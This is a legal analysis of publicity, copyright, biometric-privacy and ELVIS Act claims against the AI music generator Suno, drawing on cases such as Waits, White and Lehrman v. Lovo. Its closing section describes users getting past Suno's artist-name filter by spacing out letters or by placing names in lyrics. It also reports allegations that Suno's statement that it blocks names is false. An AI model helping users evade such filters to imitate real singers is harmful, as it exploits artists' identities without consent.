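Tom Waits, who refuses to do commercials, won a similar case over a 1988 radio advertisement for Doritos. The ad agency had based it on his song "Step Right Up" and hired a musician who had performed Waits's songs for years. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 for the imitation of his voice and $2 million in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit upheld both awards in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992).

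The judge in that trial told the jurors that the imitation had to make people who knew Waits's voice believe he was the singer. It was not enough for the commercial to remind them of him. Waits's own lawyer agreed that the law did not protect his style.

The musicians' lawyers typed Waits's name, among others, into Suno. Under the rule from his case, "Tin Cup Psalm" would count as an imitation only if people who knew his singing took it for his, and nobody has reported asking such listeners. The songs made from Carly Simon's name would fail this test on the lawyers' account, since the lawyers don't claim that the singer sounds like her.

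*White v. Samsung* (1992) is more useful to the musicians. Samsung advertised its video recorders with a picture of a robot in a wig, gown and jewelry beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. The caption said this would still be the longest-running game show in 2012. Vanna White, the show's hostess, sued. The Ninth Circuit held that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but that she could still bring a claim under the state's judge-made law, which protects a person's identity however an advertiser evokes it. The details clearly identified her in combination, though a wig or a game board alone would have meant little.

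Under the White ruling, the musicians can rely on a song's genre, lyrics and cover image together, even if the voice is not close to theirs. A dance track about a moonwalk and a glove points to Michael Jackson much as the robot pointed to White. A Hawaiian song with a ukulele doesn't point to Israel Kamakawiwo'ole in the same way, because it would suit many musicians. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the ruling let celebrities stop others from merely reminding the public of them.

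In *Jason Isbell Sues Suno, Claiming AI Music Platform Exploits Musicians' Identities*, Mehta calls the musicians' theory ambitious because it doesn't require a photograph, a direct voice clone or an exact recording. *White* didn't require any of these either, but that case was about a Samsung advertisement, and most of Suno's songs don't advertise anything.

The table applies these rules to Dunmore.

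| What a song takes from Dunmore | Copyright in her recordings | Right of publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Eight seconds copied from "Last Boat" | Infringes, unless an exception such as fair use applies | Copyright law may displace her claim |
| Her voice, in a car commercial | Does not infringe | California forbids a deliberate imitation if her voice is distinctive and widely known |
| Her voice, in an ordinary song | Does not infringe | Unsettled; Tennessee's statute comes closest to forbidding it |
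| Slow waltzes, pedal steel and ferries | Does not infringe | Generally allowed |
| Nothing, although the user typed her name | Does not infringe | The musicians say it is forbidden; no court has decided |

The three appeals court rulings interpret California law and don't bind the federal court in Boston. Some states protect less than California does. The Massachusetts statute covers a person's "name, portrait or picture" but does not mention voice. Under that statute, a Massachusetts singer might have a better claim over the use of her name than over an excellent imitation of her singing.

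### Two actors and their cloned voices

The closest decision about AI concerns speech. Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software, hired the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400 respectively. Lehrman says he was told his recordings were for academic research, and Sage says she was told hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. They allege that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

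In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (July 2025), a federal judge in New York let the plaintiffs' publicity claims go ahead. New York's civil rights law restricts the commercial use of a person's voice, and the judge read it as covering a digital clone. He also allowed claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices. But he dismissed the copyright claim over the clones' output because, under section 114(b), new speech in an imitated voice does not copy a recording.

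This was an early ruling, in which the judge had to assume that the actors' allegations were true. Still, it helps the musicians, because neither actor was famous and their claims didn't depend on an advertisement. It helps their retrieval-key theory less, because Lovo's customers picked Paul Lehrman's alleged clone from a menu under the name "Kyle Snow", so a filter that blocked his real name would have made no difference. The actors could also more easily show whose voice it was, since Lovo had allegedly built each clone from one person's recordings. Isbell would have to show that a song imitates his voice at all, or persuade the court that he doesn't need to.

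On 20 August, Saylor (2026), a judge in the same Boston court, decided part of the copyright suit against Suno by Anthony Justice and other independent musicians, but left the main questions open. Suno had argued that federal copyright law displaced their claim under Tennessee's consumer protection statute. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc*, the plaintiffs didn't defend the claim and said they had meant to bring a different one, so the judge dismissed it without deciding whether Suno was right.

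He let the challenged copyright claims continue, even though the plaintiffs hadn't identified any output that copied their own songs. They had provided about 100 examples that resembled other people's songs or contained artist identifiers, which helped make their claim plausible at this stage. Isbell's case is before a different judge and raises different claims. But if that judge takes a similar approach, the musicians' demonstrations may be enough to get past a motion to dismiss, even without comparison songs.

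### Speech, copyright and standing

Suno made at least three arguments in its motion of 3 November. The musicians replaced their complaint three weeks later, so their answers to these arguments come mainly from the original complaint and the changes they made to it.

Suno's free speech argument starts with the studio producer who asks for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". The First Amendment strongly protects songs and most statements about real people, but it protects advertising less. Partly for this reason, many publicity laws apply only when someone uses a person's identity for advertising or trade. A user who privately types Isbell's name to describe a sound isn't using it for either purpose, and a court would be unlikely to find that the user had done anything wrong.

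The musicians suing the company, however, say that its own conduct is what matters. A court case about a video game gives them some support. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California appeals court considered *Band Hero*, which let players make realistic figures of the band No Doubt perform other artists' songs. The band had agreed to appear in the game, but not to having its figures perform other artists' songs. The court rejected Activision's First Amendment defense because the game reproduced the musicians' likenesses without transforming them. It made no difference that players chose the songs. But the game showed recognizable figures of the band members, whereas many of Suno's songs may share only a genre with the artist.

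The musicians also borrow wording from Illinois law to show a commercial use. The law covers the public "holding out" of someone's identity in connection with a sale. Isbell and colleagues argue that Suno did this by announcing that it had trained on nearly all the music online, letting users type names, and approaching creators who taught people to imitate artists. The first argument seems weak, because customers learn nothing about Isbell in particular from a statement about nearly all music. The tutorials that name an artist are better evidence, if Suno is responsible for them.

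Suno's copyright argument relies on preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Klein reports that Suno says Congress chose not to protect artistic style and that the musicians' claims would create "a shadow state law IP regime". Section 114(b) supports this argument because it permits soundalike recordings, and that permission would have little effect if every state could forbid them.

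The musicians offer three replies:

- A person's identity is not a work of authorship, so copyright law doesn't cover it.
- The performer owns the identity, while a label may own the recording, so the two rights can't be equivalent.
- States have their own interest in protecting people, and the copyright statute preserves state rights over things that copyright doesn't cover.

The first reply is the most convincing, because a voice is not a fixed work like a recording. The Ninth Circuit accepted much the same reasoning in *Midler* and *Waits*. The third reply depends on the first, because the statute preserves those state rights only if identity is outside copyright.

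In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the singer Debra Laws sued over a sample of her recording in a song by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J. Sony had licensed the sample from the label that controlled the recording. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law displaced her publicity claims, even though she was suing over her own voice. The court distinguished *Midler* and *Waits* because the advertisers in those cases had imitated a singer's voice without using the singer's recording.

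This is a problem for Suno, which stresses in the copyright suits that its songs contain no samples. If that is true, the songs look more like the commercials in *Midler* than the sample in *Laws*. Suno's preemption argument is therefore stronger against claims over style than against claims over voice. A court could accept the argument for a country song that only fits Isbell's style and reject it for one that listeners think he sang.

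The third argument concerned standing, the requirement that a plaintiff has personally suffered the harm alleged. According to Houghton, Suno argued that the original four musicians couldn't sue under the laws of states where they didn't live, or on behalf of dead artists. Isbell lives in Tennessee, Lowery in Georgia, Forsyth in Texas and Calle in Florida. Their complaint relied on the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, including two Illinois statutes.

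The musicians might have survived this objection without new plaintiffs. In the *Asacol* antitrust case (2018), the appeals court above the Boston court allowed class representatives to pursue claims under other states' laws if success under one law would more or less determine success under the others. Suno could reply that publicity laws differ too much for that. The original complaint's own definitions of who may join show how much they differ for musicians who have died:

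| Law | Which deceased musicians the proposed class includes |
|---|---|
| New York | Those who died on or after 29 May 2021 |
| Tennessee | Those who died within 10 years, or longer ago if the right has stayed in continuous commercial use |
| Puerto Rico | Those whose identity Suno used within 25 years of their death |
| Pennsylvania | Those who died within 30 years |
| Florida | Those who died within 40 years |
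| Texas | Those who died within 50 years |
| Ohio | Those who died within 60 years |
| Hawaii | Those who died within 70 years |
| Washington | 10 years, or 75 if the identity had commercial value at death |

These limits exclude some of the musicians in the demonstrations. Hector Lavoe, whose voice the lawyers say they hear in one of Suno's songs, died in New York in 1993, too early for New York's law to cover him and too long ago for Puerto Rico's 25-year limit.

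### The new plaintiffs and the November order

The plaintiffs responded to the standing argument by adding 16 plaintiffs in their amended complaint of 24 November. The new plaintiffs include The Chicks, the techno producer Carl Craig, the singer and accordionist Franz Nicolay, and the representatives of Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. Colón's surviving spouse is suing for him, according to Costa. Houghton counts living plaintiffs in ten more states, including California, Illinois, New York and Massachusetts. With the four states of the original plaintiffs, that would cover all 14.

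Houghton thinks adding the new plaintiffs "directly neutralizes" the objection. It probably does resolve the issue of residence, but each new plaintiff must still show that Suno used their identity in a way the relevant state's law forbids. Adding plaintiffs also doesn't affect Suno's arguments about speech and copyright.

The timing suggests that the amendment was routine. Under the federal rules, plaintiffs may amend a complaint once without permission within 21 days after a defendant serves a motion to dismiss. Suno filed its motion on 3 November, and the musicians amended their complaint 21 days later. Judge Kelley denied the motion the next day.

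Courts often call such a motion moot when a new complaint has replaced the one it challenged, because there is nothing left to decide. Jackson (2026), a judge in an unrelated case, did so in May. A US District Court did the same in a dispute over YouTube videos, after the plaintiff had amended the complaint under the same 21-day rule. Judge Kelley's denial seems to have been the same kind of decision, whether or not she used the word "moot".

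A defendant normally has 14 days to respond to an amended complaint, so Suno would have until 8 December to renew its motion unless the court or the parties set another date.

### Is a token a voiceprint?

Unlike the other claims, the Illinois biometric claim doesn't require a song that sounds like anyone. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, restricts how companies collect fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints. A company must first tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written consent. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. The musicians say Suno did none of this, according to Music Business Worldwide.

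A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving any further harm. Since 2024, repeatedly collecting the same data from one person in the same way has counted as a single violation. Suno might owe a hypothetical class of 2,000 Illinois singers between $2 million and $10 million, a small amount for a company worth billions. An order to delete the data might affect Suno more if its model couldn't work without it.

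The statute doesn't define "voiceprint". Isbell and colleagues argue that Suno's audio tokens qualify because they capture pitch, resonance, breath and timing, and because Suno stored them under singers' names. They compare this to a bank's use of voice to check callers' identities.

A bank's voiceprint is more like the speaker embeddings used to match voices, which keep what distinguishes a speaker and discard most of the rest. A codec's tokens are closer to a compressed music file, in that they keep nearly everything, including the drums, so that a decoder can rebuild the sound. If any data that software could use to identify a singer counted as a voiceprint, the millions of songs stored by every streaming service would count too.

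The musicians' best response is that Suno attached names to the data, but the two sides dispute whether it did, and a streaming service also stores singers' names beside their recordings. Courts have sometimes read the statute narrowly. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that it didn't cover Facebook's numerical "face signatures" of people who didn't use the service, because the signatures couldn't identify anyone.

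The musicians also point out that Suno asks for consent when users save their own voices. In the consent form, Suno acknowledges that the data involved "may be considered biometric information under certain laws". This shows that Suno knew about such laws, but it doesn't establish whether training creates the same kind of data. Training a music model doesn't require comparing two recordings, as Suno must do to verify a user.

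Location is another problem, because the Illinois statute generally applies only to conduct that takes place primarily and substantially in Illinois. Isbell and colleagues say the conduct meets this requirement because the affected singers live and record in the state and Suno sells subscriptions there. But to explain why the suit belongs in Boston, they also say that Suno directed every act in the complaint from Massachusetts and carried out much of the conduct there. Suno will probably cite that passage against the Illinois claim.

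### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Isbell's own state, Tennessee, has the law that best fits imitation. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect in July 2024. It defines a voice as a sound that is readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person, whether the voice is real or simulated, so an AI imitation can count.

The act forbids using a person's name or voice in advertising without consent. It also forbids publishing or otherwise making available a person's voice while knowing that the person hasn't authorized it. It prohibits supplying software or another tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorization. The act makes exceptions for uses that the First Amendment protects.

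The provision on tools seems aimed at products like an app with a menu of celebrity voices. Suno can argue that its primary function is to make songs, most of which imitate nobody, and its usage records might well support this. The musicians' description of Suno as a "name-indexed musician-experience platform" would fit the provision better, but they would need evidence that people mainly use it that way. The rule against making a voice available is a greater risk to Suno, because it has no "primary purpose" requirement and isn't limited to advertising. That breadth also brings the rule closest to forbidding what section 114(b) allows, so Suno's preemption argument may be strongest there.

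The act covers human imitators too. In November 2025, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under it because the company's advertising agency had hired a tribute singer to sound as much like Cash as possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). GW Law identifies the singer as Shawn Barker. The case closely resembles *Midler*, so it may not show how far the act applies beyond advertisements.

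Elvis Presley's rights holders sued Suno on 6 November 2026 in a federal court in California, under both Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the state's judge-made right of publicity. They submitted nearly 50 recordings as evidence that Suno infringed his likeness and their copyrights. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports their claim that the voice in the recordings is "readily identifiable" as Presley's, which matches the act's definition. Presley died in 1977, but Tennessee's right lasts as long as his heirs or licensees keep using it commercially.

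The Presley complaint focuses more on the sound of the singer's voice than Isbell's does. *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Costa, 2026) quotes the complaint's description of a "warm velvety resonance". The California court must also follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings on preemption, including *Midler* and *Waits*, while Judge Kelley need not. The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same product.

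### A proposed federal right

A federal law could reduce these differences. The NO FAKES Act, which senators and representatives from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The bill would cover only highly realistic replicas that are readily identifiable as a particular person, so it would not cover a song that matched only Dunmore's genre.

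The bill would also cover products primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of specific people, and would require online platforms to remove replicas after a complaint. It would override some state laws on digital replicas but preserve those that existed by 2 January 2025, including the ELVIS Act. The bill doesn't appear to have become law. Presley's rights holders and the 20 musicians were still relying on state law in November 2026, which they would have had less reason to do under a federal right.

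### What a leaky filter proves

A prompt filter is not in itself a defense if a song unlawfully imitates Dunmore's voice. The filter matters mainly where liability depends on what the company intended or knew.

Blocking artist names helps Suno most on the question of intent. *Midler* concerned deliberate imitation, and a company that blocks "Tom Waits" is plainly not inviting people to type it. A user who gets past the filter by putting spaces between the letters is the one seeking an imitation. The filter also supports Suno's position on the ELVIS Act's provision about tools, because a product designed primarily to copy singers would be unlikely to block their names. This defense is weaker when Suno accepts an ordinary spelling, as it did with "Carly Simon", because the user did not have to evade the filter.

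The filter could also help show knowledge. Suno has to recognize a name to block it, so it can't easily claim it thought the artist had agreed to be imitated. Isbell and colleagues go further and call the filter a "pretext". But Suno could know that Waits hasn't given permission without knowing that a particular song contains his voice. It generates songs automatically and, as far as its public statements show, doesn't compare the finished singing with his. A court might have to decide whether a company can avoid knowledge by not checking.

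What Suno learned later may matter more, because since 31 August it has had a detailed list of names and spellings that got through, and any that still work are harder to excuse as oversights. The Presley complaint alleges another gap, in which Suno produced an Elvis-like voice in October when a user put his name in the lyrics. *엘비스 측 "수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위"…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다* (송, 2026) reports that Presley's rights holders call Suno's claim to block names plainly false. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) quotes Suno's answer that it doesn't allow such prompts and is "always working to strengthen our guardrails".

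A defendant's knowledge can increase the damages even where it isn't needed to establish a violation. Massachusetts lets a judge triple the damages for a knowing use of someone's name. In Waits's case, the agency's lawyer had warned of a serious risk that Waits would sue, and the agency had recorded an alternative version with another singer. Frito-Lay chose the imitation anyway, and the punitive damages came to more than five times the award for the imitation itself. The musicians could compare this with Suno's switch from refusing artists' names to replacing them with broad genre tags. Suno could reply that the tags are also a way to avoid imitating anyone.

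In the copyright case *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court treated the absence of filters on file-sharing services as further evidence that the companies wanted people to infringe, but said that failing to filter would not be enough to make them liable without other evidence of intent. By analogy, gaps in Suno's filter would be most damaging if the musicians could also prove that Suno knowingly paid people to teach customers how to get around it.

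If Suno fixes the gaps in its blocking, the federal rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using the fix to prove that the company was at fault before. Suno's public statements have no such protection. If "we do not allow prompts for specific artists' names" is untrue, the statement could be a deceptive business practice even if no song sounds like a real singer, and the judge in *Lovo* let claims of that general kind proceed. However, the musicians' original complaint lists no consumer protection statute.

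The filter is almost irrelevant to the Illinois claim, because if Suno took voiceprints without consent, it did so when it processed the recordings, before any user typed a name.
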